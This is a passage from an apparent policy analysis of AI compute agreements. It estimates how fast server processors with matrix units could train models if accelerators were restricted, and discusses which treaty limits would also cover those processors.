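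A limit on accelerators may matter less as ordinary processors become faster at the same work. Intel has included matrix units in its server processors since 2023, and IBM and Arm have added matrix instructions to their designs. Each core of the Intel processors can do 1,024 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers. In theory, a processor with 128 such cores running at two billion cycles per second would reach 262 trillion operations per second, more than twice the V100's top speed and about a quarter of the H100's. The processor's TPP would be about 4,200, well above the H20's.

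These processors also serve as hosts. A typical server has two hosts and eight accelerators, and eight H100s would together be about 15 times as fast as the two hosts. Even if a restriction stopped the accelerators from doing any part of training, the hosts could do it alone with a slowdown factor of about 15. In the earlier example, where a cheater has ten times as many chips as the original developer used, a three-month training run would then take four and a half months. Slower memory would probably lengthen this, but the factor is well below the 40 needed to make the run last a year.

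Koopmanschap and Barten leave ordinary processors and consumer GPUs out of their review, and say that further research must establish whether owners could use them to break an agreement. Some other limits extend to these processors more easily than instruction limits do. The TPP formula applies to any chip that multiplies and adds, and a bandwidth cap around a group of servers also covers the hosts inside it. Hosts need branches and loops to run operating systems, databases and other data centre software, so a treaty could at most require manufacturers to leave out the matrix units, and the older vector instructions would remain.
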